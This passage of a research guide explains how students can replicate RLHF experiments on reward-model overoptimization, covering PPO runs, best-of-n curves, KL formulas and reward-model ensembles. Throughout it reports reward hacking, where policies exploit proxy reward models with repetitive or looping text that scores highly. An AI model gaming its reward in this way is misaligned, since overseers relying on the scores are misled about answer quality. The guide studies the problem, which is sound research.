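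Students can't retrain the models on a small budget to reproduce how win rate changes with model size, but they can measure the trend again with the released models. Huang and colleagues released an SFT model, a reward model and a PPO model for each size and seed, 36 in all. The largest needs about 14 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so it can generate summaries on a 24-gigabyte card. A team could compare all 12 PPO models using a newer judge and plot win rate against KL divergence, which should make the collapsed runs easy to find. This would test the published evaluation, but not whether new training runs give the same result.

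One PPO run at 1 billion parameters would use between a quarter and two-thirds of the $300 that a three-person Stanford team had. It needs about 40 gigabytes of memory by the estimate in the previous section, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte card. Hugging Face's published command uses a batch of 64 summaries per GPU, or 512 across eight GPUs. A student with a single card has to raise the gradient accumulation setting from 4 to 32 to keep the batch at 512. Starting from the released SFT and reward models saves little money, but it skips two training stages where the student could introduce bugs.

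Students who care more about the outcome than about PPO itself can use RLOO. According to Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), RLOO runs twice as fast as PPO with 1-billion-parameter models and uses 50% to 70% less memory. Two RLOO runs with different seeds may therefore cost about as much as one PPO run.

### Later research on the same data

Researchers still use Pythia and the Reddit summaries to test new methods, so students have more results to compare with their own, but the published numbers don't agree well. In *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), a 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model won 48.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. PPO raised this to 57.3%, DPO to 61.2% and the paper's new method to 68.1%. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Its SFT model won 42.3%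 of comparisons, RLOO raised this to 75.3%, and the paper's own method, which keeps updating the reward model during training, reached 81.6%.

PPO added 9 points in one paper, and the closely related RLOO added 33 in the other. The algorithm could partly explain the difference, but so could the judge, the SFT model and the tuning, since both methods were only baselines in their papers. Swamy and colleagues got considerably higher scores from plain DPO than earlier papers had, just by tuning it for longer. As in the Stanford task, the comparison that matters is with the student's own SFT model, scored by the same judge.

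Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good as one of equal size at choosing the best of several summaries. Using the smaller model would save students memory. But PPO exploits a reward model's mistakes much more than best-of-n sampling does, so the collapsed runs are a reason not to assume that a tiny reward model would also work for PPO.

### PPO on HelpSteer3 with half a billion parameters

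Moving from summaries to general instructions makes the task harder, as a 2026 project by a single developer shows. For *Aligning Qwen2.5-0.5B LLM with RLHF*, the developer wrote SFT, reward-model and PPO code for Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct. The data was HelpSteer3, a set of about 38,000 training preferences from Nvidia that covers general questions, science, code and several languages. All the models wrote answers to 2,017 validation prompts, and the project's own reward model scored them:

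| Model | Highest score of the three | Average reward | Median length in tokens | Answers that hit the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.5% | −3.36 | 334 | 8.1% |
| After SFT | 23.5% | −3.61 | 360 | 10.2% |
| After PPO | 23.2% | −3.58 | 363 | 11.6% |

The remaining 4.8% of prompts were ties. The first column makes the starting model look further ahead than it was, because the SFT and PPO models are similar and split wins between them. In direct comparisons, the SFT model beat the starting model on 37.8% of prompts and the PPO model beat it on 38.9%.

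SFT lowered the average reward by 0.25, and PPO recovered only 0.03 of that. The starting model was the instruct version of Qwen, which had already had preference training, and imitating HelpSteer3's preferred answers seems to have undone some of it. With the base version, SFT would probably have looked like an improvement.

The PPO result is harder to interpret. The PPO model beat the SFT model on 44.2% of prompts, but there is no count of ties for that pair, so it isn't clear which model won more often. PPO gained almost nothing, even with the advantage of being judged by the same reward model it had trained against. But the developer trained cautiously, with 397 updates of a low-rank adapter at a tenth of the learning rate that Huang and colleagues used, so the run is weak evidence of what PPO can do for a model of this size.

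Reading the answers revealed repetition that the averages had hidden. In 16.1% of the PPO model's answers, more than a quarter of the four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 7.5% of the starting model's answers. Thirty-six of the PPO model's answers combined heavy repetition with a reward above 2, far above the average of −3.58, and some of PPO's biggest wins were answers stuck in loops. The reward model had ranked 71.6% of validation pairs correctly, which is higher than any Pythia reward model managed on Reddit summaries, although the datasets are too different for a fair comparison. As in the collapsed Pythia runs, the reward model gave high scores to text that no person would choose, despite its good accuracy on human pairs.

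Small models can gain from PPO on easier tasks. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) compared SFT and PPO for five small models on three datasets, and found a statistically significant gain in three of the 15 model-dataset pairs. Pythia 410M and SmolLM2 360M gained the most, with estimated win rates of about 60% over SFT on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Pythia 70M hardly improved. PPO helped only when the SFT model was already fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) below about 20. A student can measure perplexity in minutes and compare the SFT model with its starting model in little more time, so both checks are worth doing before the first PPO run.

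## Overoptimization curves from best-of-n sampling

In the previous section, overoptimization left two collapsed Pythia runs with high rewards and unreadable summaries. Finding where it begins requires measuring true quality many times during optimization, and human judgements are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a large reward model. Half of its experiment needs no policy training, which makes it one of the best targets for a student team.

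### A reward model in place of the labellers

The OpenAI team used a trained reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and treated its scores as ground truth. A policy generated pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. The team labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy then selected the answer it scored highest among n new answers to each prompt, and the gold model scored the selected answers.

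Single prompts are erratic, so the overoptimization curve appears only in an average over many of them. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top one was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

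On average, the gold score first rose with n and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Extra passes over the same data made little difference. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 pairs and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

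Gao and colleagues warn that the threshold may be specific to their set-up, because other results inside OpenAI partly contradicted it. Newer base models may also need less data. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,000 pairs, and it ranked about 80% of held-out pairs correctly. They kept only pairs that their gold reward could separate, which makes the task easier. A student should include one dataset of 1,000 pairs or fewer to test whether the chosen model has a threshold.

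A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of optimization.

### Two formulas for the gold score

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the starting policy, and wrote their formulas in terms of its square root, d. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the fits were:

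best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is a fitted coefficient that describes how strongly further optimization lowers it. Both depend on the proxy, and for best-of-n both changed smoothly with the proxy's size. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty, which earlier sections also call β.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the formula then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

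The best-of-n curve is a parabola in d. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β), the peak's position, as the maximum gold score.) If α is 0.6 and β is 0.15, the gold score peaks at 0.6 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or an n of about 148.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
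| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.383 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.538 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.593 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.600 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.572 |
| 4,096 | 7.32 | 2.71 | 0.525 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.397 |

This curve is very flat near its peak. Between n = 148 and n = 1,024, the gold score falls by only 0.03, which a student could easily mistake for noise. The fall is much easier to see with a worse proxy. With β at 0.25, the peak moves to about n = 10, and by n = 1,000 the entire gain is lost.

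Since d² is the KL divergence, the formula becomes α × d − β × KL, and an ordinary linear regression without an intercept estimates both coefficients. A student can fit it to the points up to n = 100, write down the predicted curve, and then plot the remaining points.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the decline after it is much more gradual than for best-of-n because log d grows slowly. With the same α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the peak would be at a KL divergence of about 400 nats, although real fits give the two methods different coefficients. Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

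PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n picks among answers sampled from the starting policy, whereas each PPO update moves the policy further from where it began, partly in directions that don't affect the reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing the two methods. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked more alike, but PPO peaked somewhat higher. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the team suspected that this finding depended on the settings it used.

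### The KL divergence of best-of-n

No one has to run the policy twice to find the KL divergence of best-of-n, because a formula gives it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, we give each possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that the proxy scores lower. A randomly drawn answer is equally likely to have any rank. The highest of n independent ranks has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as the original policy to produce an answer of rank u. The KL divergence is the average, over selected answers, of the logarithm of this ratio, log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the highest of n ranks is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

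The argument assumes that the ranks are continuous, which requires that no single answer has a noticeable probability and no two answers tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula otherwise gives only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better answer almost every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n.

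For a language model, the formula closely approximates the KL divergence as long as n times the probability of the selected answer is far below 1, as it easily is for a paragraph sampled at temperature 1. It fails for prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the bound loose even at an n of about 20. It also fails at low sampling temperatures. A student can count exact duplicates among each prompt's answers and drop prompts with many of them. Where duplicates remain, the plot's horizontal axis overstates the KL divergence, but the gold scores are still right.

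### One pool of answers for every n

An appendix to OpenAI's *WebGPT* (2021) describes an efficient estimator for best-of-n. It draws a single pool of N answers per prompt, takes the answer with the highest proxy score from every possible subset of size n, and averages the gold scores of those answers. This makes better use of the samples than measuring best-of-64 by repeatedly drawing 64 new answers and gold-scoring only the one with the highest proxy score, which wastes most of them.

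Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy score, with rank 1 the lowest and rank N the highest. The answer at rank i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Its weight is therefore

wᵢ = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate is the sum of each answer's weight times its gold score.

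For example, suppose a pool of four answers has gold scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, listed from lowest to highest proxy score. For n = 1, the estimate is the plain average, 0.50. It rises to 0.58 for n = 2, where the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. It then falls to 0.53 for n = 3 and 0.40 for n = 4, the gold score of the answer with the highest proxy score.

With thousands of answers, the numbers of combinations become too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by cancelling the common factors and multiplying small ratios. An equivalent method gives the top answer a weight of n/N and works down the ranks, multiplying the weight at rank i by (i − n)/(i − 1) to get the weight at rank i − 1. If several answers tie on proxy score, each should get the group's average gold score.

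The estimates for different n come from the same answers, so their errors are correlated, and a smooth curve can still be wrong at every n. Resampling whole prompts with replacement and redrawing the curve a few hundred times gives a realistic error band. The right-hand end of the curve, where the fall should appear, is the least certain because at n = N the estimate rests on one answer per prompt. It's best to make the pool several times larger than the n at which the curve is expected to peak.

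### What 500 prompts cost

The table is based on a 1-billion-parameter policy that generates 10,000 tokens per second on an H100 in large batches, with prompts averaging 100 tokens and answers 200. Students can check the generation speed of their own set-up with a ten-minute test. For gold scoring, the table uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model and the 400 trillion operations per second assumed in the previous section.

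| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Generation (hours) | Gold scoring (hours) | Highest KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,024 | 512,000 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 4,096 | 2 million | 11 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 60,000 | 30 million | 167 | 100 | 10.0 |

The cost grows in proportion to N, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Quadrupling the spending adds 1.4 nats, so students can't afford to reach the far end of the original curve.

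The proxies need less compute. A team could have the gold model label 64,000 pairs of answers to a separate set of prompts, then train half-billion-parameter proxies on 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and all 64,000 pairs, with three seeds for each size. Labelling the pairs, training the 12 proxies and scoring the 1,024-answer pool with each would add under three hours. The whole experiment would take just over seven H100-hours, or $22 at $3 an hour. An actual implementation might take three times as long, but it would still cost less than one Stanford student's credit.

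If the difference in score between the answer chosen at the peak and the one chosen at the largest n has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, its average over 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.022. The worked curve's fall of 0.03 at n = 1,024 would be too small to detect with that many prompts, but its fall of 0.075 at n = 4,096 would be detectable.

A student can skip generation and gold scoring by using the public dataset behind *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which has 12,600 gold-scored answers from a Pythia policy to each of 1,000 prompts. Best-of-n sampling from all 12,600 answers reaches a KL divergence of 8.4 nats from the policy. By the same arithmetic, a half-billion-parameter proxy would need about 1.3 H100-hours to score the answers to 500 of those prompts, and a smaller one would need much less.

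### Why the gold score may keep rising

Many students who run this experiment will get a gold curve that rises and flattens but never falls. That doesn't necessarily mean a bug.

If the curve keeps rising, the simplest explanation is that n was too small. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that best-of-n depends on a narrow part of the proxy's range. At n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the proxy's ranking. If the proxy misjudges only the top 0.1% of answers, the damage hardly shows until n reaches the high hundreds. So a pool of 256 answers can't show that a proxy is safe at n = 10,000, however steadily its curve rises.

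The proxy may also be too good, or its mistakes may be harmless. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selection then favours answers whose noise happens to be high, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. If the noise and the gold score have equal variance, half of every gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore think the gold score falls because, as n grows, the selected answers look less and less like the proxy's training data, and what the proxy learned from that data stops applying.

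Gui and colleagues analyzed other kinds of independent noise when the gold score is bounded. With normally distributed errors, the gold score keeps improving as n grows. With Laplace-distributed errors, which are more often large, it plateaus. With still heavier tails, the highest proxy scores come mostly from huge errors, and the gold score eventually falls back to the average for a random answer. It can end up even lower if the proxy's errors are largest on bad answers. In simulations with very heavy tails, every curve turned down by n = 512. A student can repeat these simulations on a laptop without a language model, which is also a good way to test the estimator's code.

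They found few downturns with real reward models. On public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering maths, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following, failures were rare and all in coding. A pool of 32 reaches only 2.5 nats, so this is weak evidence about larger n. Their own pools had 256 answers per maths problem. When four reward models scored those answers together with the question, no curve had a statistically clear fall. One model's curve did fall clearly when the question was left out, with the share of its picks that were correct peaking at n = 4 and dropping by 6 percentage points by n = 256.

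More training data has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters, which is about what a student team could afford. They put the gold and proxy scores on a common scale and measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not match. At n = 64, this share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. It is worth plotting in any replication because it can be measured even if the gold curve never turns down. *APLOT* (2025) proposes a method for training better proxies and reports that the gold score rose across the whole range tested, although a team promoting its own method has an obvious interest in that result.

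The last possibility is that the proxy and gold models are too alike. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that differs from the gold model only by a constant gets every score wrong but still ranks all answers correctly, so it can't cause a fall in the gold score. More realistically, two reward models built on the same base model may share blind spots. An answer that exploits a shared blind spot raises both scores, so the plot shows an improvement where a person reading the answers would see none. Gao and colleagues, whose gold and proxy models all came from the GPT-3 family, list this kind of correlation among the limits of their method.

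A student who wants to see the gold score peak and then fall should therefore start with a weak proxy: a small model from a different family than the gold model, trained on a few thousand pairs with some labels flipped. It would be wrong to tune the proxy until the fall appears and then report it as a discovery. A fairer test is to vary the amount of training data and predict that the peak will move to a larger n as the data grows. A curve that hasn't turned by the largest n in the pool can still support that prediction.

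### Newer results on the same curve

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the public pool with very small proxies. They trained 44-million-parameter Pythia models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs, with correct labels and with 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each combination with four seeds. Each proxy then scored all 12,600 answers to 800 prompts.

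The gold score showed the classic rise and fall in some runs with correct labels, but the pattern was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less data. For some proxies, the gold score fell from the start, so a random answer was the best choice. For others, it fell or stayed level and then rose at large n. A student who trains one tiny proxy could get any of these shapes, so it's worth plotting every seed separately before averaging.

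Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, the gold score under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. This is too broad. Suppose the gold score is 1 for answers that the proxy ranks between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, 0 between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001%, 1 within the top 0.001%, and 0 for answers below the top 10%. The expected gold score is then 0.10 at n = 1, 0.95 at n = 50, 0.06 at n = 5,000 and 0.99 at n = 500,000, so it turns twice. Gui and colleagues proved a narrower version that is consistent with this example: the best-of-n curve can't turn more often than the average gold score does as proxy rank rises. Stopping at the first fall is therefore safe only if the average gold score has a single peak across proxy ranks. A student can check this quickly by plotting the average gold score within bands of proxy rank.

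Both results suggest choosing n by checking a sample of answers against the gold model. Khalaf and colleagues turned this into an algorithm that finds the peak from a set of paired proxy and gold scores. They also tested a softer form of selection, in which answers with higher proxy scores are more likely to be picked but the top-scoring one isn't always chosen. With the right setting, this reached the same peak and declined much less at large n. This is an easy extension because a student can test it on an existing pool of answers.

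Work in 2022 did not settle how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They tested each proxy on 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data raised it slightly less than the one before.

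For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation between ten trained models, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the fits are too close to show which formula is right. The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, because every prompt supplied 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so some of the benefit of more data may come from seeing more kinds of prompts. A student could separate the two effects by holding the number of comparisons at 6,000 and spreading them over 20, 200 or 2,000 prompts.

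### A gold model is not a human

No human judges the answers in these experiments. The gold model is a larger reward model with its own errors, so a rising gold score might not mean that people would prefer the answers. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation. Their set-up measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model that labels its training data, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. A real system has both gaps, so the curves probably make optimization look safer than it is.

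Perfectly consistent labels make the problem worse, as they did with the film-review classifier, and sampling labels from a Bradley–Terry model is again an easy fix. When Aouad and colleagues did this, about a third of the labels flipped, and the peak still grew with the data in much the same way.

Comparing the gold model with other judges also helps, though only to a limited extent. Wang and colleagues averaged two 8-billion-parameter gold models and compared the result with language-model judges from two unrelated families. The judges agreed with the gold choice on 85% to 87% of pairs. But all these models could share a bias toward, say, long and confident answers. Agreement on ordinary pairs is also weak evidence of agreement on the unusual answers that win at large n. For WebGPT, OpenAI used a reward model trained on separate data to predict which answers people would prefer. The predictions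 held for n up to 64, but OpenAI expected them to be too optimistic for large enough n.

Human ratings don't offer an easy way around this. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tested a method for forecasting how much human ratings would improve as selection by a proxy gets stronger. The method was reliable only for small shifts away from the original answers, and best-of-n usually shifts them further. Of 2,101 points with n between 2 and 64, only four fell within the checked range, all at n = 2.

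As with the film reviews, the objection limits what a replication can show but doesn't make the experiment pointless. A student can add a small human check in an afternoon by printing 100 pairs of answers, one chosen at the n where the gold score peaks and one at the largest n, hiding which is which, and having two people pick the better one. With 100 pairs the standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is enough to detect a clear preference but not a slight one. If the readers prefer the answers from the largest n even though the gold model scores them lower, the gold model is the first thing to question.

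## Overoptimization curves from PPO with open models

Unlike best-of-n sampling, PPO can find text that the starting policy would almost never produce, and reward models are least reliable on such text. The main open reproduction of Gao and colleagues' experiment is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Thomas Coste and three colleagues replaced OpenAI's private models with public ones and also tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one.

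### The experiment with public models

The policy was Pythia 1.4B, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers from AlpacaFarm. It generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions. The gold model, a 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm reward model trained on human preferences, labelled the pairs. The team trained proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters on those labels. The proxies ranked between 60% and 75% of held-out pairs correctly.

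Coste and colleagues also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With correct labels, they found it difficult to see the gold score fall under best-of-n, even at n = 12,500. The fall appeared when they used the flipped labels, and larger proxies and more training data both raised the gold score, as in the original study. In PPO runs of 3,000 steps, the gold score also rose and then fell.

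This qualitative match supports the shape of the original curves but doesn't test the two fitted formulas. The PPO plots would be poorly suited to testing them because the team estimated the KL divergence as the average of half the squared log-ratio, which is accurate only while the policy stays close to its starting point. An answer with a log-ratio of 20 nats counts as 200 if the code squares the total for the whole answer. The distortion is much smaller if the code squares each token's log-ratio and then sums the squares. A student who wants to compare a new plot with the published one should log both this estimate and the plain average log-ratio.

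The published settings also give a misleading batch size for training the proxies. They list 32, but one pass over 46,000 pairs took 359 steps, or about 128 pairs per step. The team presumably put 32 pairs on each of four GPUs, so training on a single GPU with a batch size of 32 will make four times as many updates.

### Combining five reward models

Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same pairs from the same starting model. Only the random initial values of the output layer and the order of the data differed. The team compared three ways of turning five scores into one reward:

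- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score, which the team calls worst-case optimization
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer.

Suppose five proxies score a sensible answer and a repetitive one, and the first proxy happens to overrate repetition:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
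| Sensible | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Repetitive | 3.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

One faulty proxy is enough to give the repetitive answer the higher mean, while the other two rules rank the sensible answer first. At λ = 0.1, however, the repetitive answer would win narrowly, by 1.01 to 1.00. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked, but a good value for one set of proxies may not suit another. Doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, which affects the ranking in the same way as doubling λ.

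The lowest-score rule can fail because the Bradley–Terry loss fixes only score differences, so two equally good proxies can score everything at different levels. If one proxy scores every answer two points lower than the others do, its score is nearly always the lowest, and the ensemble behaves like a single model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small multiple of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the training loss. This takes one extra line of code and pulls each pair's average score towards zero.

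### How much the ensembles helped

Under best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy with correct labels, and by about 75% with flipped labels. Those percentages depend on where the gold model's zero lies, so win rates are easier to interpret. With flipped labels, the answers chosen by each of the three ensembles beat those chosen by single proxies on about 58% of prompts. The curve for the mean turned down only with flipped labels, and the curves for the lowest-score and variance rules never did.

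The ensembles worked less well with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced the fall in gold score but didn't prevent it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 prevented the fall while barely lowering the gold score, and the ensembles stayed close to their best in a 10,000-step test. A single proxy needed β = 0.2 to avoid the fall, and the gold score ended up noticeably lower. The policy had little room to improve at β = 0.2, because drifting 20 nats from the starting policy lowers the reward by 4 points, compared with 0.2 points at β = 0.01.

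Part of the benefit of an ensemble is that it reduces the risk of relying on a single proxy trained from a bad seed. The single-proxy curves are averages over five proxies, some of which led to overoptimization while others didn't. Validation loss did not predict which ones would. The proxy with the highest loss was not overoptimized at all, while some with lower losses were. Similarly, reward-model accuracy did not predict which 1-billion-parameter Pythia runs would collapse on Reddit summaries. Ensembles of four or five proxies did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

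In one printed example, the ensemble improved the style of the answer but made a fact less accurate. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on one proxy repeated over and over that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub, and gave its distance as 10 miles. A policy trained with the variance rule gave a varied, fluent answer that placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is less than 15 miles to the south.

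### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues conclude that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization under best-of-n and under PPO with a small penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, were less optimistic after working with human preferences. They pretrained T5 language models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters from scratch, five times at each size, and trained five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members share pretraining with ensembles whose members don't.

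For both summaries and dialogue, the reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, with standard deviations below one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidate answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

Summaries of Reddit posts chosen from 64 candidates by a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the SFT model's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons, on average across reward models. Averaging the scores of five reward models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. In reinforcement learning, the score from a larger evaluation model fell in many runs that used ensembles with shared pretraining, but rarely in runs that used ensembles with separate pretraining.

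Some failures affected every ensemble. When the team trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

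The scored example shows why no rule for combining scores helps in these cases. If all five proxies overrate repetition, they might give the repetitive answer 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and 3.2. The mean is then 3.0, the lowest score is 2.8 and the variance is only 0.02, so all three rules prefer the repetitive answer to the sensible one by a wide margin.

The two studies are mostly compatible because their proxies had different kinds of error. Randomly flipping labels doesn't create a consistent preference for lists or long answers, so each proxy is likely to learn different errors from the noise, and an ensemble can cancel them. Human choices do contain small, consistent preferences. In the Reddit data, for instance, the preferred summaries are slightly longer. Every reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning then exaggerates it.

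The two papers' results conflict over the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found it at or near the top in most best-of-n comparisons and found the lowest-score rule inferior overall. But they drew at most 64 answers, a KL divergence of about 3 nats, while Coste and colleagues went past 8 nats. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments probably stopped before the point where the mean starts to fail.

The disagreement about ensembles with shared pretraining, the only kind most students can afford, is harder to resolve. These ensembles nearly eliminated overoptimization in one study and helped modestly in the other. A student using a gold model should expect a result closer to the first, but shouldn't assume that it carries over to human labels. One inexpensive check is to record the average answer length, the share of answers with lists and the share of repeated phrases at every checkpoint, and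 compare them with the preference data. This needs no gold model and can reveal errors that all five proxies share.

### Starting from the released files

The *llm_optimization* repository on GitHub holds the code from Coste and colleagues. It also links to the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter model for training proxies, the gold-labelled preference pairs, and the pool of 12,600 scored answers per prompt described in the previous section. The pool is the most valuable part because generating and scoring it took about 700 A100-hours. Even at $1 an hour, that is more than twice the credit of a three-person Stanford team. With these files, a student can train a 44-million-parameter proxy with one command and measure its best-of-n curve with another.

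The released files help less with PPO. A PPO policy generates new answers, so the student has to run the gold model, which they must download separately by following AlpacaFarm's instructions. A student who substitutes a newer gold model also has to relabel the preference pairs with it. Otherwise the experiment would mix overoptimization with ordinary disagreement between the two gold models. The code runs the gold model only after training has finished, so its 14 gigabytes (in a 16-bit format) don't have to fit in memory alongside the policy.

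The code is ageing. In April 2025, RepositoryStats' *tlc4418 / llm_optimization* page showed six commits, the latest from two months earlier. In June 2026, an automatically generated catalogue page for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* still listed the repository, with an open licence and dependency files but no automated tests. The training scripts depend on trlx and Open-Assistant, both older open-source projects, so version conflicts are likely. If installation takes more than a day or two, it makes sense to keep the models and data but train with TRL's RLOO trainer, using a reward function that calls the five proxies and returns the lowest score.

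### Why PPO curves take more runs

PPO requires a separate training run for every proxy, combination rule, value of β and seed. Under best-of-n, a student can test another proxy by rescoring the same pool of answers, and an ensemble by combining the existing scores.

The main PPO comparison in the ensemble study takes 48 runs, not counting any search for a good β. For each of the two versions of the labels, it covers five single proxies and three ensembles with three PPO seeds each, which makes 24 runs. The best-of-n comparison covers the same proxies and ensembles with a single pool.

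The points along a PPO curve also come from one continuous run. A policy that goes wrong at step 1,000 affects every later point, so 20 checkpoints are far from independent. Separate runs reach different KL divergences, so only the runs that drifted furthest contribute to the right-hand end of an averaged curve, and they may be the worst ones. The average can then bend down partly because the mix of runs has changed. Plotting each run as its own line avoids this.

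Eisenstein and colleagues raise another objection to reading a whole curve off one run. A policy halfway through training may not be the best available at its KL divergence, since longer training with a stronger penalty might have reached a higher reward at the same distance. They therefore trained a separate policy for each penalty, roughly to convergence. This gives a cleaner measurement, but every point requires a full run. For a student, checkpoints from a few seeds are the better choice, provided that the report describes the result as the path of training and not as the best achievable trade-off.

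### Collecting new preferences between rounds

The experiments so far train the proxy only once. Companies often collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers and train again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the same AlpacaFarm gold model labelled the pairs, and the team trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most proxies started from the released 70-million-parameter model.

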